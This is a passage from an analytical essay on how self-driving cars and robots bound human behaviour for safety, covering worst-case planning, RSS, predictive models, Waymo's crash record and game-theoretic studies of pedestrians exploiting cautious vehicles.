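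A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how slowly a car may have to travel to satisfy the formula. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a nine-year-old outside her school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the federal crash investigators' preliminary report, draws on video from a school camera and the taxi. The child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. At that speed, the formula requires $T$ to be at least 0.76 seconds. If the child needed only a third of a second to get from behind the SUV into the taxi's path, the formula would have limited the taxi to about 7 mph.

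The child reported minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* summarises Waymo's account, which says the taxi braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Braking removed about seven-eighths of the taxi's kinetic energy, but a constraint that forbids all contact does not distinguish a slower collision from a faster one. The road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" so near a school at drop-off time. In control terms, the regulator is asking which bound on people's behaviour the taxi should assume on that street at that hour.

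Driving at a jogging pace past every bus stop would also create safety risks. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe a driver who was extremely cautious at stop and yield signs and had four accidents in four years. None was legally her fault, and in three of them another vehicle hit her from behind. One case is weak evidence, but it is plausible that extreme caution leads to such collisions, because the drivers behind may not expect the car to slow down or stop.

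#### The freezing robot problem

A worst-case planner may find no safe action when there are enough people around. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a small quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 m/s in a room 3.66 m square while a person walks around at 1 m/s. The quadcopter must stay out of a small square around her at any height. From the centre of the room, she can reach any corner in 2.6 seconds, and in that time the quadcopter can fly at most 65 cm. No plan longer than a few seconds is therefore safe against every path she might take. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) reports a comparison in which a robot that planned for the worst case had to leave the environment.

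Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner judges every path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Stopping can itself be dangerous in a moving crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that more accurate predictions would not solve it, because even if the planner knew exactly where each person would walk in the robot's absence, those paths might leave no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that predicts each person separately does not account for this.

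### Rules about reasonable behaviour

A designer can narrow the bound by excluding what no reasonable road user would do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their scheme, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the conventions of careful driving into formulas. A car behind another in the same lane must keep a gap of at least

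$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_r\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_r\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates at $a_r$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the designer considers reasonable to expect.

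If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of half a second, $a_r = 2$, $b_r = 5$ and $b_f = 8$ m/s², the required gap is 29 m. If the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting a fallen tree, the gap would have to be 54 m. If the designer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², 14 m is enough. The theorem is valid in all three cases, so it cannot determine which value of $b_f$ to use. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to consider, but leaves the numbers to developers and regulators.

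RSS has similar rules for cutting in, for right of way and for places the car cannot see into. For the last of these, the designer assumes a top speed for anyone who might emerge, and this number matters as much as $b_f$. If a hidden child is one metre from the lane and the designer assumes she runs at 2 m/s, $T$ is half a second and the safe speed, $2aT$, is 5 m/s. If the designer assumes 4 m/s, the safe speed falls to 2.5 m/s.

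If every road user follows the rules, they will not collide with each other. If only one car does, RSS guarantees only that this car will not be to blame for a collision. A child who runs out faster than the assumed limit can still be hurt. RSS therefore makes the behaviour assumption easier to satisfy but the constraint assumption harder to satisfy, because the constraint set excludes only collisions for which the car is responsible.

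Reasonable behaviour also differs from what the law requires. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe junctions without signals where the law requires drivers to give way to traffic from the right, but drivers often decide whether to give way based on street width, lighting or the presence of shops. A bound that assumed drivers follow the law there would fail regularly.

### Learned predictions and how far to trust them

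A learned predictor can narrow the bound further because it takes the situation into account. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) uses Trajectron++, a neural network whose inputs include lane boundaries and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. The network predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution. The planner cuts off the distribution's tails and computes every position the other car could reach with the remaining range of actions. It then keeps its own car at least 1.5 m from those positions.

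The prediction also relies on the assumption that people behave like those in the training data. A driver who makes a U-turn where almost everyone goes straight violates this assumption, and the predictor may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

#### Widening the bound after a surprise

Fisac and colleagues' remedy is to keep checking the prediction against what the person does. They start from a standard model in which a person chooses an action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability

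$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(x,a')}}.$$

$Q(x,a)$ measures how well the action serves her presumed goal, such as walking to the door by a short route. Psychologists interpret $\beta$ as how rational she is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the planner's confidence in the model, because a person who seems irrational may be avoiding a coffee spill that the robot's sensors missed. The predictions concentrate on the direct route when $\beta$ is high and spread evenly over all her possible actions as $\beta$ approaches zero.

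A small example shows how fast the confidence changes. Suppose the person can go straight ($Q = 0$) or swerve ($Q = -1$), and the planner starts with equal belief in $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The probability of a swerve is 0.7% under the first value and 38% under the second. If she swerves once, Bayes' rule raises the belief in the lower value from 50% to 98%, and the predicted chance of another swerve rises from 19% to 37%. After that it takes about nine straight steps to bring the two beliefs level again. The planner thus becomes cautious at once and relaxes slowly, which is the safer way round. (Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of $\beta$ and gradually discount old observations.)

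The quadcopter accepts a plan if the estimated probability of a collision is at most 1%. It still relies on a worst-case bound for its own tracking errors, such as those caused by air currents. In demonstrations that Bajcsy describes, fixing $\beta$ at 20 led to a collision. When the quadcopter instead estimated the confidence in flight, it avoided the person even after she turned unexpectedly.

Nakamura and Bansal apply the same idea to Trajectron++ by dividing the variance of its predictions by a confidence between some minimum and 1. For example, if the predicted acceleration has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the central 95% runs from about −1 to 1 m/s². A confidence of 0.1 widens that range to about −3.1 to 3.1 m/s². In one of their driving scenarios, a human driver makes a U-turn across the automated car's path. The automated car detects the danger too late and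 crashes when it uses the original predictions, but with the adjusted ones it detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops before the stop line.

These results are promising, but although the method no longer assumes that people match the model, it makes two other assumptions. The first is that the widest bound is wide enough. The designer chose the limits of the widened range in the example, and a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² falls outside them. The second is that people show early enough that they are departing from the model. Bajcsy computed the shortest time in which a robot could learn that a walker in a bookshop was behaving in a way its model did not include. It ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the walker started. These times depend on the model and the setting, but a person at the kerb may be in the lane after a quarter of a second. Nakamura and Bansal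 also assume that the robot knows the person's state, so the method does not cover a child hidden behind an SUV.

#### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction can also put a region around each person's predicted position that contains their actual position with, say, 95% probability. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that stays out of these regions and was tested in a driving simulator with pedestrians at an intersection.

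If 20 people are near the crossing, each with a 95% region and independent errors, at least one will be outside her region 64% of the time. An engineer can instead calibrate on the largest error across the crowd. This gives a 95% chance that all of them stay inside their regions, but it enlarges every region and brings back some of the freezing.

The method also assumes that the people the system encounters are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption by enlarging the prediction regions after each miss and shrinking them after each success. The long-run share of misses then stays close to the target however people behave. But this guarantee covers only the average, so misses may still cluster at particular times, such as when a school lets out.

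### Predictions that depend on the car

Let $p(a \mid x, \pi)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$ in situation $x$ when the car follows policy $\pi$. The training data record how people reacted to an old policy $\pi_0$, often that of human drivers. The planner uses $p(a \mid x, \pi_0)$ to choose a better policy $\pi_1$, but once the car follows $\pi_1$, people act according to $p(a \mid x, \pi_1)$.

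Suppose drivers usually pass a crossing at 10 m/s, and 95% of the pedestrians wait for them. A planner that relies on this figure but approaches at 5 m/s for comfort may find far more people stepping out, because a slower car looks as if it is giving way. Engineers can record new data with the new policy, but if they use these data to improve the policy again, the problem returns. Repeating the process may lead to a policy that fits its own predictions, though nothing guarantees it. Nobody needs to learn or scheme for this to happen, since each pedestrian may be meeting the car for the first time. (Pedestrians who discover that a cautious car always yields make the problem worse.)

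The worst-case game avoids the circularity because its bound on the pedestrian's behavior includes both waiting and stepping out, whatever the car does. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the person does not react to the robot. This is plausible for a small drone but less so for a car, and if the person does keep clear of the drone, a collision is less likely. Lindemann and colleagues likewise assume that the pedestrians' paths come from a distribution that the car does not affect.

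#### Planning with the person's reaction

Researchers in interaction-aware planning reply that the planner should also predict how people will react to the robot. Trautman and Krause model the robot and the people jointly, so that paths on which everyone gives way a little become likely. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the approach in 488 runs through a university cafeteria. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. This is the strongest reply to the worst-case view, because the less cautious model produced the safer robot. However, a slow indoor robot can rely on people stepping aside at little risk, while relying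 on it at 30 mph could be fatal.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, went further and let the car plan actions to influence the other driver. In a driving simulator, it would move in front of a human driver to make her slow down, or edge backwards at an intersection to encourage her to go first. These manoeuvres are efficient if she responds as the model predicts, but if she is looking at her phone, she may not brake when the car moves in front of her. The method therefore also assumes that people respond to the car's actions as modelled, including actions that human drivers rarely take and for which there are few data.

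Bajcsy combines the two approaches in a simulated roundabout. When the robot car guards against everything the other driver could do, it makes needless evasive manoeuvres and abandons its merge. With an interactive model, the car infers from the other driver's behaviour that she tends to cooperate, and shrinks the set of unsafe states so that the merge can go ahead. If her actions stop matching the model, the car returns to the full worst-case set. A version without this check collided. The design seems sensible, but unlike a purely worst-case design, it may switch back too late, when the car can no longer guarantee safety against everything the other driver could do.

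Bajcsy and Fisac hope that generative models trained on vast records of human behaviour will allow better bounds on what people might do. They consider it an open problem to make such a model pessimistic enough to guarantee safety without making the machine useless.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles for researchers to measure their crash rate directly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was uneven reporting. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.

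The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 actual crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises the automated cars' crash count. This left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the study gives no crash rates for its competitors.

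Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, compared with 222 billion miles by people in the same urban areas. Both figures leave out freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
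| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The mix of cities does not explain the reduction. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over Waymo's miles, and Waymo's 64 is 67% fewer. Austin's figure is based on two crashes. Among the other three cities, the human rate varies more than Waymo's, which may partly reflect different thresholds for reporting damage, $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California.

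Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Some of that reduction comes from empty cars, since nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often, and the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference.

This is good evidence that, where and when Waymo operated, its cars crashed less often than human drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues warn that a car is not safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted. The roads also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit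 was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit.

The record provides much less evidence about the behaviour bound. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, so the true rate of pedestrian crashes could be anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. There were three crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above that of human drivers, with an even wider range of uncertainty. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 over the same distance and would have none about a third of the time.

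More data would narrow these ranges but would still describe the whole service. The crash rate depends on the sensors, the predictor, the planner, the choice of streets, the remote staff who advise the cars, and the drivers and pedestrians who get out of the way. A car can have a good record despite a badly wrong behaviour bound if people rarely test it or if another part of the system compensates. Other drivers who keep running into a car can also give it a poor record, even if its guarantee against hitting pedestrians is valid.

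Waymo's cars have a good overall record but have failed specifically around school buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past school buses with flashing red lights. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it reviewed happened after Waymo said its software fix was in place. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Crash rates hardly reflect these violations, because a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody.

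## People who change their behaviour in response to the controller

A behaviour bound can fit people when a car enters service and fail a year later, once they have got used to the car. For example, the worst-case speed limit near people waiting one second from the lane was 10 m/s. If they learn that the car always stops, they may wait only 0.8 seconds from the lane, which lowers the limit to 8 m/s. The designer can slow the car to match, but people may then wait even closer.

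When people change what they do because of how the system treats them, this strategic response can cause harm even if everyone stays inside the bound. Suppose the cameras miss one in every 100,000 people who step out. The car then misses one person in every two million encounters if 5% of the pedestrians it meets step out, but one in every 200,000 if 50% do.

### The game of Chicken

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the other players do. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for one player. A best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player gains by being the only one to change.

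In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver's best response is to keep going if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will keep going. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and each driver wants to convince the other that he won't swerve.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied the game of chicken to crosswalks. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, his summary of the paper for Planetizen, he says that pedestrians on most streets today give way to cars even when they have the right of way. According to The Register (2016), they do so because they know that a human driver may behave unpredictably or fail to see them. A cautious automated car removes that doubt, so the pedestrian's best response is to walk. Millard-Ball concludes that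 pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, adds that this disadvantage could slow the cars in city traffic and hamper their adoption.

Millard-Ball's argument assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his caveat that while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road, pedestrians may wait because they are unsure which kind is coming. They have less reason to wait where the self-driving cars are taxis that are easy to recognise. His prediction is also mainly about delay. Someone who steps in front of a car that reliably stops is not hurt, so the prediction alone does not establish a safety problem.

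### When always yielding raises the risk

Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, supply that step with a simulation. A human driver and an automated car meet on a narrow road with gravel on both sides. If both slow down, they can pass each other on the paved part. If the human keeps going at full speed, the automated car has to move onto the gravel to keep its safety distance, and it may crash there. The simulation produced four sets of payoffs and risks. The first, called Type A, represents encounters such as those at a stop sign:

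| Human driver | Automated car | Human's payoff | Car's payoff | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Yields | 65.51 | 65.51 | 0.00078 |
| Pushes ahead | Yields | 96.80 | 17.93 | 0.00109 |
| Cooperates | Pushes ahead | 17.93 | 96.80 | 0.00109 |
| Pushes ahead | Pushes ahead | −69.23 | −69.23 | 0.00147 |

These payoffs make the encounter a game of Chicken. The human gains 31.29 by pushing ahead if the car yields, but she does better to give way if the car pushes ahead.

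Zhang and colleagues assume that people learn from experience which action pays more. In one of their three learning rules, the share $h$ of people who cooperate changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h(1 - h)\,(R_C - R_D),$$

where $R_C$ and $R_D$ are the average payoffs from cooperating and pushing. If the car always yields, $R_C - R_D = -31.29$ whatever the others do, so $h$ falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for a mixture of the three rules. As people learn to push, the risk per encounter rises from 0.00078 to 0.00109, or by 40%. The worst-case design starts out safe and becomes less so because people learn to rely on it.

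#### The threshold for cooperation

Now suppose the car yields with probability $p$. Cooperation pays if

$$65.51p + 17.93(1 - p) > 96.80p - 69.23(1 - p),$$

which simplifies to $87.16 > 118.45p$, or $p < 0.736$. If the car yields slightly less often than 73.6% of the time, people learn to cooperate, and the risk is about

$$0.736 \times 0.00078 + 0.264 \times 0.00109 \approx 0.00086.$$

This is 21% below the risk with a car that always yields. It is also below the risk of 0.00095 in the game's mixed equilibrium, where each side yields with probability 73.6% and neither can gain by changing that probability.

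A fixed rate of yielding would be fragile. If the designer overestimates the threshold and sets the rate at 75%, people still learn to push, but a quarter of the time the car does not yield. The risk is then 0.00119, higher than if the car always yielded. Even at the right rate, the same problem arises temporarily while people are still learning.

Zhang and colleagues' method is more robust because it is a feedback controller. The car observes the share of people who cooperate, $h$, and yields with probability $0.736 - G(1 - h)$, where $G$ is a positive gain. With $G = 1$ and 90% of people cooperating, it yields 64% of the time. If the designer wrongly set the threshold at 0.78, the loop would settle with about 96% of people cooperating. However, the fleet would have to measure $h$, and the model assumes that all automated cars follow the same policy, whereas a competitor's cars that always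 yielded would teach people that they don't need to cooperate.

The benefits are also uneven. At the threshold, the average human payoff falls from 96.8 to 52.9, while the car's rises from 17.9 to 73.8. The total increases, but the person who encounters the car loses time while the car and its passengers gain it.

#### The other three cases

The ranking of the risks differs between cases:

| Type | Example | Both yield | One pushes | Both push | Threshold for $p$ |
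|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop sign | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | 0.00147 | 74% |
| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | 0.00172 | 95% |
| C | Lane change | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | 0.00150 | 1.4% |
| D | High-speed lane change | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 | 17% |

In Types B and D, the risk is lowest when exactly one side pushes ahead. If people learn to push ahead of a car that always yields, the result is the safest outcome. If both drivers yielded on a road with falling rocks, for example, they would spend longer in danger while they worked out who should go first.

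In Type C, mutual yielding is safest, as at the stop sign, but people lose almost nothing when both sides push. The car would have to push more than 98% of the time before people gained by cooperating, and the risk would then be only about 0.3% lower than with a car that always yields. Therefore, only Type A, of the four cases, gives a substantial safety argument against always yielding.

These payoffs and risks come from a simulation, and a real stop sign may not have the Type A ordering. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have only two intentions and cannot change them during an encounter, that the payoffs stay fixed, and that they did not test the method with realistic vehicle dynamics. Their result is best read as a counterexample to the claim that a more cautious controller always makes the whole system safer. It doesn't show how often that claim fails on real roads.

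There is some experimental evidence that people learn to exploit cooperative agents. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Shirado and Christakis, who placed software agents in a network of human players. When the agents always cooperated, people exploited them, and most eventually stopped cooperating. However, the players faced no risk of physical injury, as a pedestrian near a car does.

### Playing Chicken with a real vehicle

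*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) moved the game from the computer to the physical world. Its model, Sequential Chicken, measures every loss in seconds. In a single round, suppose yielding loses one second and a crash counts as a loss of $U$ seconds. If the other side pushes with probability $q$, pushing loses $qU$ seconds on average, so the two choices are equally good when $q = 1/U$. With $U = 100$, each side pushes 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and both push at once in one round out of 10,000. A small probability of a very bad outcome is therefore enough to make yielding worthwhile.

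Sequential Chicken links many such rounds. The pedestrian is $x$ squares from the point where the paths cross and the vehicle is $y$ squares away. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). The value of a position to the two players is the equilibrium value of a game whose outcomes are the next positions:

$$V(y, x) = \operatorname{Nash}\begin{bmatrix} V(y-1, x-1) & V(y-1, x-2) \\ V(y-2, x-1) & V(y-2, x-2) \end{bmatrix}.$$

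The computer works backwards from arrivals and collisions, as in the reachability calculation for a safety filter. In the solution, each player becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will.

#### The Lincoln experiment

At the University of Lincoln, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small automated vehicle carrying a passenger. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s. Participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to about a third of normal walking speed. Whenever the vehicle and the participant were on course to meet, the vehicle chose between full and half speed every half second, using the model's probabilities and treating a crash as equal to losing 100 seconds.

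The researchers removed pedestrians from the vehicle's obstacle map so that it would not simply avoid them. The passenger therefore had to hold down a switch that cut power to the motors when released. Participants learned from the printed instructions that if this passenger intervened, they would count as "dead" and fail the crossing.

Hardly anyone had yielded at a distance of 4 m, and almost everyone had by the time they reached the collision point. The model fitted this pattern closely when Soni and Fox set the crash penalty to 3 seconds. Within the last metre, it predicted that about half of the remaining pedestrians would yield at each step, but nearly all did. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close, so this figure is not very informative.

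Nobody would accept a real road collision to save 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the figure is so low because a collision at this speed would hardly hurt, and because participants expected the passenger to step in. The model also counts being very near the vehicle as a crash, so part of the 3 seconds may be time participants would give up to avoid an uncomfortably close encounter. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

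The passenger made three emergency stops. All three participants said afterwards that they had been testing him and would have been less aggressive without this protection. These are only three incidents in 540 crossings, and people's accounts of their own motives can be unreliable. Still, the incidents are a direct example of people taking more risk because they expect a safety mechanism to work.

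Soni and Fox call the study a proof of concept. The fit assumes that both sides play optimally and value a crash equally, although the value programmed into the vehicle was over 30 times the one they inferred for pedestrians. Neither side could swerve. Every participant met the same kind of controller, so the experiment cannot show whether people are more assertive towards a vehicle that always yields. Testing this would require a second group and a measure of how each person's behaviour changed from the first crossing to the last.

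### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025, Waymo changed how its taxis treat other road users. That June, SFist, a San Francisco news site, relayed a report that the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared it. David Margines, a product director, said that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what other drivers expect. He also said the company's data showed the cars had become safer, but SFist had not seen those data.

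Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, who said the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic and the service could not otherwise have grown in busy San Francisco. For example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Bindley told NPR (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025) that the cars used to give way whenever two vehicles reached a four-way stop together, but that a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn.

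These reasons only partly overlap with the game-theoretic argument. Neither manager said that people had learned to exploit the cars, or that the change was meant to discourage them from doing so.

Some drivers say they exploit Waymo's caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a video in which Riley Rojas says she goes first at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the automated car will stop. This is the best response that the theory predicts, but the evidence is one person's statement on TikTok. Other people quoted in the article say the cars have become more aggressive, and one puts the increase at "15%", which is an impression rather than a measurement.

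Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how often drivers take a Waymo's turn with how often they take a human driver's turn at the same junctions. They could also make this comparison before and after a software change that makes Waymos more assertive, to see whether assertiveness makes people more cooperative.

#### Violations since the change

In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Passengers and bystanders told Bindley about rolling stops and lane changes without a signal, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully and follow the rules of the road.

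The school bus violations are much better documented. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's recall filing, in which Waymo said it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software determined that a car stopped for a bus was in the way, the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, breaking a law that protects children. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while students were getting on and off buses. According to the district, the company refused.

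Other violations probably have different causes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo taxis had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. These incidents look more like failures to recognise an unusual situation than attempts to take priority over other road users, and the regulator did not blame assertive driving.

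Waymo's crash rate per million miles has been falling over the same period, according to an analysis reported in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Assertiveness is therefore less likely to have greatly increased crashes overall, though the rate might have fallen faster with more cautious cars.

### Should a car threaten people?

The proposals of Zhang and colleagues and of Soni and Fox face the moral objection that a car should not put one person at risk to teach others to give way. The person it meets when it does not give way may be a child, a visitor or someone who cannot see it, and may have done nothing to exploit it. A lower average risk in the population does not answer that person's complaint that the car could have stopped and the designer chose not to make it stop.

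Assertive driving also conflicts with the safety guarantee. A car can be assertive and still remain in its safe set by braking late. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² has to start 25 m before the crossing. With full braking at 5 m/s², it can wait until it is 10 m away, so for another 1.5 seconds it appears not to be yielding. But a pedestrian who knows about the safety filter knows that the car will stop, and has no reason to back down. Waiting until the last moment also uses up the margin that protects people on a wet road.

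Soni and Fox propose replacing the threat of a collision with smaller but more frequent penalties, such as coming uncomfortably close. This is better than deliberately risking injury, but frightening people is still a harm, and a startled person may stumble. A gentler penalty is delay. In the Type A game, pushing would stop being worthwhile if the car yielded in a way that reduced the other driver's payoff by just over 31 units, for instance by stopping early and moving off slowly. That would also delay the car's own passengers and the traffic behind it.

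Road rules offer another answer, because a car that takes its lawful turn at a stop sign isn't threatening anyone. Zhang and colleagues' model doesn't include right of way, so taking one's own turn and taking someone else's count as the same action. The difference matters for judging Waymo, because a car that goes first after arriving first is driving normally, while one that moves towards a pedestrian still on the crosswalk is pressuring someone who has priority. Likewise, pedestrians who step onto a crosswalk in front of an automated car may only be using a right that human drivers have long ignored.

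#### Changing the payoffs from outside

Enforcement can give people a reason to cooperate even if the car always yields. In the Type A game, the expected fine for pushing has to exceed 31.29 units, so if police catch one offender in 100, the fine must be more than 3,129 units. Everyone would then learn to cooperate with a car that always yields, and the risk would be 0.00078, lower than the 0.00086 that the car could achieve by sometimes pushing. In this model, adequate enforcement is therefore safer than the threat of pushing, but it is difficult to catch enough offenders.

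The law has recently focused on traffic violations by driverless cars. Until July 2026, California police could not cite these cars for moving violations. Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) reports that police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer, which the state's motor vehicle department then reviews. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* reports that many places that allow driverless cars still lack a clear procedure for handling violations. Such notices matter here because a company has an incentive to make its cars more aggressive if it loses time and customers when they yield too readily but pays little when they break a rule.

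Street design can reduce the number of encounters in which somebody has to back down. In his Planetizen article, Millard-Ball describes two opposite ways to do this. A city could remove crosswalks, fence off pavements and punish jaywalkers, making walking harder so that automated cars can go faster. Or it could give more streets over to pedestrians and move passenger drop-offs to the edge of busy commercial districts, accepting that cars will be slow where there are many people.

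### What the models assume about people

A payoff model can predict how people will behave around a car that hasn't been built, which data recorded around existing cars cannot do. Designers need this prediction to judge whether a behaviour bound will shift. The model can also identify the quantity that matters, such as the 31.29 units a driver gains by pushing. But the prediction depends on what people want and how well they pursue it.

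The two models make different assumptions about how people respond to the risk of a crash. Zhang and colleagues' drivers are short-sighted, learning from their average payoffs and ignoring the small risk of a crash, which only the automated cars can estimate. Soni and Fox's pedestrians weigh that risk against their time and choose optimally at every step. Even a very small risk could be enough to deter people who are more like these pedestrians, but a slightly higher risk will not deter people who are more like the drivers, so the car has to delay them instead.

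Many people also obey traffic rules for reasons that neither model includes. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite a study by Yagil, who found that a sense of obligation to the law was the main predictor of how men cross, while perceived danger was a better predictor for women. Someone who waits out of obligation may keep waiting after the danger has gone. Yagil also found that pedestrians are more likely to break the rules after seeing someone else do so. A habit of walking out in front of automated cars could therefore start slowly and then spread faster than it would if people learned only from their own experience.

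Other people may simply enjoy making the car stop. Rasouli and Tsotsos mention that people have maliciously mistreated robots in shopping malls, and expect that some people will step in front of empty cars just to disrupt them. For them the stop itself is the reward, so a threshold calculated for drivers in a hurry would be wrong.

Finally, some people do not respond to incentives. The nine-year-old whom a Waymo taxi hit in Santa Monica was hurrying across the road outside her school, and how automated cars yield is unlikely to have affected her decision. A designer who uses a game-theoretic model to predict how most adults will adapt still needs a worst-case bound for children like her.

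## Prices, retraining and the response of whole populations

A hospital may score each discharged patient's risk of readmission and send a nurse to visit those with high scores. If the visits work, the hospital's records will show many frail patients who did not come back. A model retrained on those records may give similar patients low scores, so they no longer get visits. The hospital has unintentionally created a feedback loop by acting on the scores and then training the next model on the results.

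Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use hospital readmission as their example of a self-defeating prediction and a score for a patient's risk of death as their example of a self-fulfilling one. If doctors withdraw treatment because the score is high, the patient may die as a result, and the score will then look correct in the record.

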